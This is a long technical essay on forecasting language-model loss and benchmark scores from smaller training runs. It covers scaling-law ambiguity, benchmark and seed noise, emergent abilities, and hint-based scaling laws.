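Kricheli and colleagues also tested designs experimentally, using models with 5 to 77 million parameters. The first design used twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The second combined ten model sizes with twelve amounts of data, so the ratio varied much more freely. The second design forecast the held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.156 nats compared with 0.237 for the first. The first design had fitted its own training runs better.

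The 97.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1,500 comparisons come from 50 combinations of dataset, law and training stage, each fitted 30 times with different random seeds, so they are far from independent. Many of the held-out runs also had ratios outside the narrow design's range. On held-out runs that continued the narrow design's pattern, the broader design won 72.1% of the time. When the team compared similar designs using public training records, many from larger models, the broader designs won only 47% to 50% of the time. The algebra applies at any scale, but nobody has yet shown that varied ratios improve forecasts for models with billions of parameters.

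### Why Delphi's forecast could still be close

Delphi's forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss at 300 times the compute, although Delphi is one of the four ladders on which equally good fits disagreed by a factor of at least 14. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the units. Loss falls so slowly at large scale that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. On a curve with floor E and exponent α, a small change in loss is related to compute by:

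ΔL ≈ −α·(L − E)·ln(compute ratio)

Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter has a loss of 2.03 nats, only 0.21 above the floor. The table shows how much more compute it would take to lower that loss under the full law.

| Reduction in loss | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.1× |
| 1% | 1.7× |
| 2% | 3.2× |
| 4% | 14× |
| 6% | 110× |

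On this curve, a 14-fold range in compute corresponds to a range of about 4% in loss, and a 146-fold range to about 6%. The same forecast can therefore look excellent when measured in loss and poor when measured in compute. A safety rule will likewise seem stricter or looser depending on whether its limit is in loss or in effective compute.

Flatness is only part of the explanation, since 4% is still 20 times Delphi's error. The other part is that the range covers all the forecasts the small runs allowed, while the Delphi team had to choose only one. A well-chosen law can give a forecast close to the result even when the data also allow worse choices.

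In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu measured how much that choice matters by comparing several ways of forecasting Delphi's seven larger runs. They fitted their own methods to the 81 small runs.

| Method | Average error (nats) |
|---|---|
| Delphi team's own forecast | 0.0182 |
| Five-parameter Chinchilla law | 0.149 |
| TabPFN, predicting loss directly | 0.053 |
| Chinchilla law, corrected by TabPFN | 0.0093 |

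The Chinchilla law's average error was eight times that of the Delphi team's forecast. With the same constants as above, an error of 0.149 nats at 10²³ FLOP is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of almost 20 in one direction and more in the other. Some of that error may come from the fitting procedure, since many versions of the law fit these runs about equally well.

The most accurate method used TabPFN, the general-purpose table model, to predict the Chinchilla law's errors. That comparison was retrospective, and it averaged errors that differed widely between scales. They were about 0.005 nats at 10²¹ FLOP, 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³. When Li and Liu tested the method within the small runs, leaving out one compute budget at a time, the average error was 0.0044 nats. An interval based on that test would have been far too narrow for the largest run, where the error was about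 seven times as large.

### What would settle the question

Developers could reduce the ambiguity by varying the ratio of tokens to parameters within a ladder and by concentrating effort on the runs that affect the forecast most. In the earlier example with five runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, an error in the largest run shifts the forecast at 10²² FLOP by 1.4 times that error, while an error in the middle run shifts it by only 0.2 times that error. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few well-separated model sizes over many similar ones, with more tuning runs where errors have more influence and where runs take little compute. They have worked out the best allocation mathematically but haven't yet tested it.

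A developer could show how much ambiguity remains by publishing an envelope, the range of forecasts from all curves within a stated tolerance of the best fit. The developer would set the tolerance to reflect the noise in the runs and repeat the calculation for two or three different formulas. Other researchers could check the result if the small runs were public. Marin already releases Delphi's checkpoints and the data behind its plots, which made the later refits possible.

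The developer would also have to fix the law's formula, fitting procedure and any parameters set by hand before the target run. Preregistering a single number, such as the loss that Liang reported for Marin's mixture-of-experts run, tests one forecast but doesn't show what other curves would have fitted. For the Hero Run, Marin's official law sets the floor at 1.5 nats instead of estimating it from the four smaller runs. The floor is the least certain parameter in the law. If its true value is higher or lower, the forecast will be off, and an interval calculated from the fit won't reflect that.

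With enough ladders, researchers could then compare each target's actual loss with the envelope published beforehand. If the results usually fell close to the best fit, the disagreement among the other curves would matter little in practice. If they were spread across the envelopes, prediction intervals would need to be at least as wide as the envelopes. If they often fell outside, the formulas would be failing at scale, and fitting them more carefully wouldn't help.

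## How much of the error is noise in the benchmark?

Even a developer who knew the exact curve would miss the target's score, because scores also vary for reasons unrelated to scale. A different set of test questions could give a different score, and a model that samples its answers may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Scores also depend on the prompt, the grading rules, limits on time or memory, the checkpoint, and the training seed, which sets the model's random starting values and the order of its training data.

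The table shows which of these effects shrink with more questions, more sampled answers per question, or an average over more training runs.

| Source of variation | More questions | More answers per question | More training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Shrinks | No change | No change |
| Sampling of answers | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Training seed | Shrinks partly | No change | Shrinks |
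| Checkpoint | Shrinks partly | No change | Shrinks |
| Prompt, grading and computing limits | No change | No change | No change |

A longer test averages out a training run's luck on individual questions. But if one random seed produces a better model overall, that model will score higher on a test of any length. Developers train the target model only once, so they can't average out the effect of its seed.

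Changing the prompt or computing limits shifts scores systematically. If the change applies to every run, the fitted curve includes its effect, but if it is made between the small runs and the target run, the effect becomes forecast error. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap between the setups with the most and least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the developers recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits so that they wouldn't affect scores.

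### The sampling error of a score

If a model has a probability p of getting a randomly chosen question right, its score on n such questions has a standard error of:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

| Test | Score | Questions | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.9% | 1,319 | 1.2 points | ±2.4 points |
| HumanEval | 50% | 164 | 3.9 points | ±7.7 points |
| AIME, a math competition | 50% | 30 | 9.1 points | ±17.9 points |

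Forecasts fitted only to the smaller Delphi models missed the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score by 16 to 24 points, far too much for sampling error to explain.

The formula describes how much the score would vary if the developer drew a new set of similar questions each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance of answers to the same question

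Suppose a model solves half of HumanEval's problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The total variance per question is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between questions and 0.09 from sampling answers. On 164 questions, these give standard errors of 3.1 and 2.3 points, which combine to 3.9. Averaging ten answers per question cuts the standard error from sampling to 0.7 points, but the combined error falls only to 3.2.

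If only the score on those 164 questions matters, the 3.1 points don't count, and repeated sampling measures all the remaining noise. This is true of most score forecasts, because the small runs and the target are tested on the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, the small runs' scores are higher too, which raises the forecast. The variance between questions matters when a threshold is set for an ability that the test only samples. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on a wider population of similar ones.

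Published error bars don't always make clear whether they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks or only from repeated runs. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% ± 1.8 on 89 tasks, while the binomial formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench's creators for basing their confidence intervals only on repeated runs of the same tasks. Such intervals suit a forecast about those 89 tasks but are too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

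Random sampling of a model's answers can by itself move its score by several points. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's answers repeatable.

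### Differences between training runs

Researchers have measured seed noise mostly in small models, because each measurement requires another training run. In *ReScraper* (2026), five seeds of a 400-million-parameter model averaged 0.154 on a composite benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.004. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.56 points for an average over several tasks at 1.34 billion parameters, and 0.09 and 0.03 at 3.33 billion. This suggests that larger models are less noisy, but each figure comes from three seeds, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

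In the same study, drawing a different random selection of training documents at 3.33 billion parameters gave a standard deviation of 0.45 points. This was five times the standard deviation from changing the training seed on the same data source.

An average over tasks can also hide large variation on single benchmarks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared 1.3-billion-parameter models across eight seeds and found large differences in accuracy, even with the order of the data fixed, though HellaSwag was relatively stable. Fine-tuning can add more noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about twice as much variation as the ±3.4 points of sampling error on a 1,000-question test.

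Seed noise also depends on training settings. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that loss varied up to three times as much between seeds at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes. A noise estimate from one configuration may therefore be wrong for another, even at the same model size.

### Noise enters a forecast twice

Noise in the small runs tilts the fitted curve, and noise in the target run then moves the actual score away from it. For a straight-line fit, Lourie and colleagues give the effect of each small run's error on the forecast as a weight:

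h = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(x − x̄)/Sxx

Here x is the position of that small run, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the textbook prediction interval. For the five invented runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, with a target at 10²² FLOP, the weights are −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. If the smallest run scores 0.1 logits too high by luck, the line gets flatter and the forecast falls by 0.1 logits.

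If every run has independent noise with variance σ², as in the delta-method calculation, the forecast error has a variance of 4.8σ², of which 3.8σ² comes from the small runs. Halving the standard deviation of the noise in the small runs would cut the total to 1.95σ², so reducing their noise helps more than reducing the target's. The forecast's weights on the small runs add up to 1, so a shift shared by all of them, such as from an easy set of questions, moves the forecast by the same amount.

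For a claim about similar questions, a developer can add up the variances in percentage points:

variance of the error = fit variance + seed variance + question variance

Suppose the forecast is 50%, uncertainty about the curve has a standard deviation of 3 points, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Questions | Fit | Seed | Questions term | Total variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
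| 30 | 9 | 1 | 83.3 | 93.3 | ±18.9 points |
| 164 | 9 | 1 | 15.2 | 25.2 | ±9.8 points |
| 1,319 | 9 | 1 | 1.9 | 11.9 | ±6.8 points |
| Unlimited | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | ±6.2 points |

Benchmark noise sets a minimum width for the interval. Even if the curve were known perfectly, the interval for a 164-question benchmark would be ±7.9 points. For a forecast about a fixed test, the developer should replace the question variance with the variance from sampling answers. If the seed variance comes from the scores of repeated runs, it already includes some answer noise, and adding that noise again would make the interval too wide.

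The sum leaves out the possibility that the curve is wrong. In the earlier example with wrong answer keys, the developer's curve was 8 points too high. An error of that size would fall inside the interval of ±9.8 points for 164 questions but outside the interval of ±6.8 points for 1,319. A longer test would therefore make the interval miss more often, because it would narrow the interval without correcting the curve.

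### How well noise predicts forecast error

The ladder study by Bhagia and colleagues found larger errors on noisier tasks, although one task accounted for most of the relationship. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this relationship on 30 tasks. It defined noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last checkpoints, divided by its average score.

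Measuring checkpoint noise requires no extra training runs. To see whether it reflects seed noise, the team trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, changing the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Tasks with more checkpoint noise also varied more between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoint noise is therefore a good way to rank tasks by noise, but the correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large, so a developer can't use checkpoint noise directly as the seed term in the variance sum.

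The team then used a ladder to forecast the scores of OLMo 2 13B and measured the noise in those scores over the last 30 checkpoints. Noise and forecast error had a correlation of 0.65 across tasks, so noise statistically accounts for about 43% of the variation in error. Even that may overstate the role of noise, because both quantities are percentages of the model's score and a low score makes both look large.

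Averaging the small models' scores over their last five checkpoints gives more direct evidence. It reduced the forecast error on 20 of the 30 tasks. If the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce at least 20 improvements about 5% of the time, but several of the tasks are variants of the same test. The table shows some of the errors, in percentage points.

| Task | Last checkpoint only | Average of last five |
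|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.46 | 3.85 |
| BoolQ | 4.13 | 2.48 |
| HellaSwag | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.13 | 5.13 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.44 | 8.43 |
| HumanEval | 7.71 | 8.85 |
| Average score over all tasks | 1.03 | 0.86 |

Noise in the small runs seems to have caused about half of the error on GSM8K, but it caused almost none on ARC-Challenge. The 13B model's checkpoint noise on ARC-Challenge was about 1.4% of its score, or 0.9 points. The forecast missed by nine times that amount, so a wrong curve is a much better explanation than noise.

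Heineman and colleagues also tried dropping noisy parts of a benchmark. They ranked MMLU's subjects by signal-to-noise ratio, where signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similarly sized models, divided by the group's average score. The top 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and less noise around the target's score. Using them improved the choice between training datasets by 2.6 percentage points. The smaller test helps developers compare models, but a forecast of its score is not a forecast of the full MMLU score.

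Adding questions doesn't always reduce noise. A sample of 300 ARC-Easy questions had less checkpoint noise than the full AutoBencher test, which has about 30,000 questions written by a language model.

### Flawed questions

Some questions have wrong answer keys or tests that reject correct work. These flaws can lower the highest possible score, and repeated sampling doesn't remove them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

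But models can score above this ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and there was evidence that it had learned details of the solutions during training. On a successor benchmark, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. The best model still passed 80.3%, more than the 70% that would be possible if every broken task were unsolvable. Some of the flawed tests pass incomplete solutions. A developer who capped the forecast at 70% would have predicted too low a score.

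Researchers can look for flawed questions before fitting a curve. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) analyzes the answers of 114 models and flags questions that stronger models are more likely to get wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels. Wang warns that individual flawed questions are hard to identify reliably when answers vary a lot between samples, so reviewers should check flagged questions before removing them.

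### Separating noise from a wrong curve

To separate noise from the error caused by a wrong curve, a developer could train the same ladder several times with new seeds. Errors from noise would change from one ladder to the next and average out, while errors from a wrong curve would stay in the same direction. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) did something similar with models of 30 to 233 million parameters, fitting its scaling laws separately for each of three seeds. Errors varied little between seeds on ARC and OpenBookQA, but were larger and varied more on StrategyQA, a reasoning test.

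At longer distances, repeating the ladder takes little compute compared with training the target. The five invented small runs together use about 1.5% of the compute of a target at 10²² FLOP, so eight extra ladders would add about 12% to the compute of the target run. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of nine has a standard error of 1 point. Adding seed noise of 1 point in the target's score gives a combined standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If every model takes the same test and the developer samples enough answers, a gap of more than about twice that, or 2.8 points, between the average forecast and the target's score would be evidence that the curve is wrong.

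The seed noise at the target's scale would still be an assumption, so researchers should first repeat some moderately large target runs. If the gap between the forecast and the score disappeared after averaging, the developer could improve later forecasts with more seeds and checkpoints. Otherwise, the developer would need a different formula or larger runs to fit it to.

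## Can a sharp rise in accuracy be foreseen?

Extra seeds and longer tests reduce noise, but they do little to help forecast scores on a task that none of the small models can do. On GSM8K, every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the one trained with 10²³ FLOP scored 25.9%. Scores stayed flat while compute rose more than 300-fold, then climbed about 24 points over the next hundredfold increase. A forecaster with only the smaller runs would have had to predict when the climb would begin and how steep it would be.

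### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, later beat guessing at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the flat scores did not reflect a permanent limit.

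*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of metric creates many of these sharp rises in accuracy. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability q. If an answer counts as correct only when all five tokens are right, accuracy is roughly q⁵. As q rises from 40% to 60%, 80% and 95%, accuracy rises from 1% to 8%, 33% and 77%. Steady improvement on each token therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then climbs quickly.

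"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by counting the wrong tokens in each one instead of requiring a perfect match. Scores for the same outputs then improved smoothly with model size. Adding test questions also helped reveal gradual improvement, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.5% has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a hand-labeled list from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

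Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them. He thought a smooth measure would matter a great deal if it predicted exact match, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

Other researchers found jumps even with smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test, both the probability of the right choice and the Brier score improved only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and his co-authors used to look for jumps, which divides the total rise by the median step between models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give only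 8.5, too low to count as emergence, even though the last step is 70 percentage points.

The two sides now agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues state that some abilities may really appear abruptly. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six emergent tasks improved while accuracy was still flat, but they couldn't tell from this at what scale accuracy would rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it still holds after changing the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions, and after checking the mechanism inside the model. Forecasters still don't know whether anything measurable in small models predicts when accuracy will rise.

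### How errors grow on the slope

Even with a good smooth measure, the forecast becomes fragile where accuracy is rising fastest. As the Delphi example showed, a small loss error shifts a score on an S-curve from 0 to 100% by about k·p(1 − p) times the error. The p(1 − p) comes from differentiating p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit:

dp/dz = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p)

If the logit of the score p rises by 20 for every nat the loss falls (k = 20), an error of 0.01 nats in the loss shifts the score by 5 percentage points at p = 50% but by 0.4 percentage points at p = 2%.

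The small figure at 2% can be falsely reassuring, because the approximation fails for larger errors. The next table uses an uncertainty of 0.1 nats either way, which is 2 logits.

| Forecast | Symmetric range from the approximation | Range calculated in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2% to 6% | 0.3% to 13% |
| 10% | −8% to 28% | 1.5% to 45% |
| 50% | 0% to 100% | 12% to 88% |
| 90% | 72% to 108% | 55% to 98.5% |

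At a forecast of 2%, the score can fall by less than 2 points but could plausibly rise by 11. A symmetric range around the forecast includes impossible negative scores and leaves out plausible high ones. If a safety threshold were at 10%, such a range would wrongly suggest that the model was sure to stay below it. Forecasters should therefore calculate the interval in logits and convert only its endpoints to scores.

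That still assumes that possible scores spread out smoothly around the forecast. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the public Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random initializations of each. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, though at different points in training, while some of the smaller models never did. They cite earlier evidence that, on many tasks, some models of a given size solve the task reliably and others of the same size fail at it.

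If a target run has a 30% chance of learning a task and scoring 90%, and otherwise scores 5%, its expected score is about 30%, which no run would get. An 80% interval would have to stretch from 5% to 90%. Reporting the two outcomes and their probabilities would be much more informative.

Baherwani and colleagues also traced these jumps to a change in the models' attention patterns, which determine how much each part of a model draws on each earlier token. They copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the previous checkpoint. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the missing ability, which is good evidence that some jumps aren't just a result of grading. However, each of their main tests used a single prompt. A benchmark averages many questions, which a model may learn at different times, so its score can rise more gradually.

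### Stating the forecast as a range of compute

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by forecasting the compute at which a model will reach a given score. If the logit rises by s for each tenfold increase in compute, then:

logit(p) = z₀ + s·log₁₀C

log₁₀C = (logit(p) − z₀) / s

If the line rises by s logits for each tenfold increase in compute, an error of e logits in its height shifts the compute forecast for any given score by e/s powers of ten. With s = 2, an error of 1 logit shifts the forecast by half a power of ten, a factor of about 3. For example, if a model is forecast to reach 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP, with an uncertainty of 1 logit either way, the range for reaching 50% is about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same uncertainty gives a score range of 5% to 27% at 10²³ FLOP and 27% to 73% at 10²⁴ FLOP.

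The range of compute becomes lopsided when the slope is also uncertain. If the logit is −4 at 10²² FLOP, a slope of 2 per tenfold increase in compute puts the 50% point at 10²⁴ FLOP, a slope of 4 puts it at 10²³, and a slope of 1 puts it at 10²⁶. Measured in powers of ten, the late end is twice as far from 10²⁴ as the early end. The early end matters most for a safety threshold, because the developer needs to know whether the planned run could already be past that threshold. When all the small models score at chance, the data may not set a late end.

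Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, produced forecasts of this kind. They gave models extra training on examples of a task, which made accuracy start rising at an earlier stage of pretraining. With more examples, the rise came earlier still. They fitted this relationship:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

Here E is the pretraining loss at which accuracy starts to rise, D is the number of training examples, and k, α and c are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for a model without the extra training. Repeating this with many plausible values of the constants gives a range of forecasts. As in the example above, the distribution of forecasts usually peaked near the true point, with a tail toward later emergence.

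The central forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true point on four benchmarks. Snell and colleagues then left out their stronger checkpoints to test how far ahead they could forecast the rise. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could forecast it up to about four times the compute of the strongest remaining checkpoint, but only up to about twice that compute on CommonsenseQA and on CoLA, a test of grammar. These distances are short for a developer whose ladder stops at a hundredth of the target's compute.

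The 0.1-nat standard is also loose. For APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2%, the team forecast that accuracy would start rising 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. It estimated that this meant a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By that estimate, 0.15 nats corresponds to a more than fourfold increase in model size, so an error of 0.1 nats is large. The team had no model large enough to check the forecast.

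### Making the test easier

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues leave the models alone and make the test easier. They give the models hints, with a hint level H that is zero for the original test. They use three methods:

- **Truncation** shows the model the first part of a worked solution, with the final answer removed. H is the share of the solution shown.
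- **Masking** shows the solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. H is the share of words left visible.
- **Logit mixing** combines the model's predictions with those of a stronger teacher model that has seen the solution. Before choosing each token, it adds H times the teacher's raw score for every candidate to the model's own.

Small models that almost never solve a problem unaided can often solve it with hints. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7% on GSM8K. The team then fits one law to all the models and hint levels together:

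Acc(C, H) = max(F, b + (a − b)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

σ is the S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its lower and upper limits are b and a, and F is the flat score before the rise begins. β₁ is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, β₂ is the effect of one unit of hint, and β₃ sets the curve's position. The ratio β₂/β₁ is an exchange rate between hints and compute. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, the team enters its compute and sets H to zero.

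An invented example with β₁ = 2, β₂ = 5 and an S-curve from 0 to 100% shows why this helps.

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 3% | 27% |
| 10²³ (target) | 50% | 92% | 99% |

Without hints, the two small models would each solve fewer than one of 256 problems, so those scores barely reveal a trend. With full hints, they score 5% and 27%, which clearly shows that a tenfold increase in compute adds 2 logits. The 10²⁰ model's logit without hints is −6. Increasing compute another thousandfold adds 6, which gives a logit of 0, or 50% accuracy.

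The forecast assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of logits with and without hints. If it added only 1.5 logits on the original test, the target would score 18%, and if it added 2.5, the target would score 82%. The small models' unaided scores are too low to measure this slope. The best evidence comes from comparing models that can be measured at several hint levels. In those comparisons, the exchange rate between hints and compute was roughly constant for logit mixing on Delphi, but less regular for masking near the floor.

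Some hints provide no useful information. As a control, the team considered giving the model the correct answer with probability H and otherwise letting it answer normally. Accuracy is then H + (1 − H) times the unaided accuracy, so any two models that score zero unaided both score H with the hint. The team proved that such hints can't improve the best possible forecast. To be useful, a hint has to reveal differences between models that don't show up on the original test.

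### How the forecasts turned out

The table compares forecasts for the largest Delphi model, which scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The standard law is an S-curve fitted to the smaller models' unaided scores, and the hinted law uses logit mixing.

| Law | Largest run in the fit (FLOP) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 2 × 10¹⁹ | Too high |
| Standard | 10²⁰ | 13 points too low |
| Standard | 10²² | 12 points too low |
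| Hinted | 10²⁰ | Within 3 points |

Adding a few more small runs to the fit changed the standard law's forecasts from too high to too low. When fitted to two smaller models, the law forecast an AIME score of almost 100% for a Qwen2.5 model that scored 12%. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts, fitted to the same two models, was off by 3 points.

Tiny differences near zero are enough to reverse the direction of the error. These forecasts come from fitting an S-curve to two invented scores:

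| Score at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Score at 10²⁰ FLOP | Forecast at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 91% |

The undershoot is the more dangerous error, because a developer could start a run expecting 13% and get a model that scores 26%. Adding a constant to every forecast wouldn't fix this, since the standard law can miss in either direction.

Across all the combinations of model family and benchmark they tested, van Adrichem and colleagues cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The combined truncation and masking forecast beat the standard law for the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. On Delphi, though, masking alone gave forecasts that were too low and truncation alone gave forecasts that were too high when the target was more than ten times beyond the fit. Averaging the two worked well because their errors partly canceled, which may not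 happen with another model.

Logit mixing was more accurate when training runs were repeated with different seeds. With three seeds for almost every compute budget in the fit, its average error was 3.3 points over nine choices of which runs to include. With one seed per budget, it was 10.2 points. Most developers train each small model only once, so their error may be closer to 10.2 points.

The two-step baseline described earlier had more trouble because its score was very sensitive to errors in the forecast loss. At 25.9%, the slope p(1 − p) is 0.19, about three-quarters of its maximum, so the target was already close to the steepest part of the curve. The same slope applies to the hinted law, so its error of up to 3 points at that score means it forecast the logit to within about 0.16, which is impressive for an extrapolation over three powers of ten.

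### Where hinting might fail

The nine choices of small runs all forecast the GSM8K score of the same 10²³ FLOP model, which had only one seed, so they aren't nine independent tests. The scores come from only the first 256 problems, so the 25.9% score has a standard error of 2.7 points as an estimate of accuracy on similar problems.

Only Delphi is a ladder designed around a single recipe. The other four model families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3) are released chat models, so the team can't tell how much of the error comes from its scaling law and how much from differences in how developers trained each size. The team also left out of the main comparison any combination where every model scored zero, because forecasting those would be trivial. A safety team would want to see these cases, because they show how often a method forecasts a rise that doesn't happen.

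None of the forecasts has a prediction interval with tested coverage. The main comparison has five pairs of model family and benchmark. With one error per pair, split conformal prediction could guarantee at most 5/6 (83%) coverage, even if the errors were exchangeable. A developer with a threshold of 30% therefore couldn't tell from a forecast of 25% how likely the model was to cross it.

Hinting also requires verified solutions with reasoning that a weaker model can follow. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the team got these from frontier models much stronger than the models it was forecasting. A developer training the strongest model yet may have to pay experts to write the solutions. Partial solutions may not be enough for the weakest models. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% on GSM8K even when given solutions truncated to remove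 only the answer.

Logit mixing avoids that weakness but needs a capable teacher with the same token vocabulary. When the team used a teacher from within the Qwen2.5 family, some smaller models scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level. The smaller models were less confident, so the teacher had more influence over their answers. Rescaling the teacher's scores reduced the forecast error from 6.4 points to 4.8, but the team chose that correction after seeing the problem.

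In all of these tests, the model gives one answer to one question. Many dangerous capabilities involve long tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, that require many steps with tools. Researchers could replay the first part of a successful attempt as a hint and let the model finish, but the team hasn't tried this. It may be hard to do well, because the remaining steps may depend on skills that the replayed part doesn't use. It could also be expensive. The team estimates that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000.

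### Testing whether transitions are forecastable

A useful test would include models that never acquire the ability as well as models that do. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran such a test on a very small scale, training 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds and forecasting when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. An attention pattern that focuses on the previous token appeared about 975 training steps before the ability did. Intervals 300 steps wide, set by split conformal prediction, contained the actual time for all 15 held-out models. With the rule fixed in advance, the intervals contained the actual time for 10 of 10 models in one new setup and 9 of 10 in another.

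He then looked for ways to make the rule fail. In an artificial language where the warning pattern was useful for another reason, it appeared in all ten models that he had prevented from learning the ability. He removed these false alarms by requiring a second sign to appear at the same time. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability, so he replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one. The new rule worked on all five models in a further test.

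Howe shows that the timing of an abrupt change can be forecast with intervals in at least one simple case. But his models are tiny, and researchers already knew which internal pattern comes before the ability he studied. The warning also comes late, typically when the model is 84% of the way to acquiring the ability, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start a training run.

To test forecasts across model sizes, researchers could choose tasks that models learn between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. They would train a ladder of models small enough that all of them still score at chance, then publish a 90% range for the compute at which accuracy will reach, say, 50%. The larger models would need to be closely spaced, because models whose compute differs tenfold can't check a range that spans a factor of three. Eight sizes, each using twice the compute of the last, with three seeds each, would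 take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute of the largest Delphi run.

Researchers could run the same models on many tests, but the errors would be correlated across tests, so they would have to repeat the exercise with different training data and recipes. They should include tasks that models fail at every size and count how often the ranges wrongly predict success. They should also record how many seeds at each size produce a model that learns the task, since a single compute threshold doesn't describe a task that is learned in only some runs.

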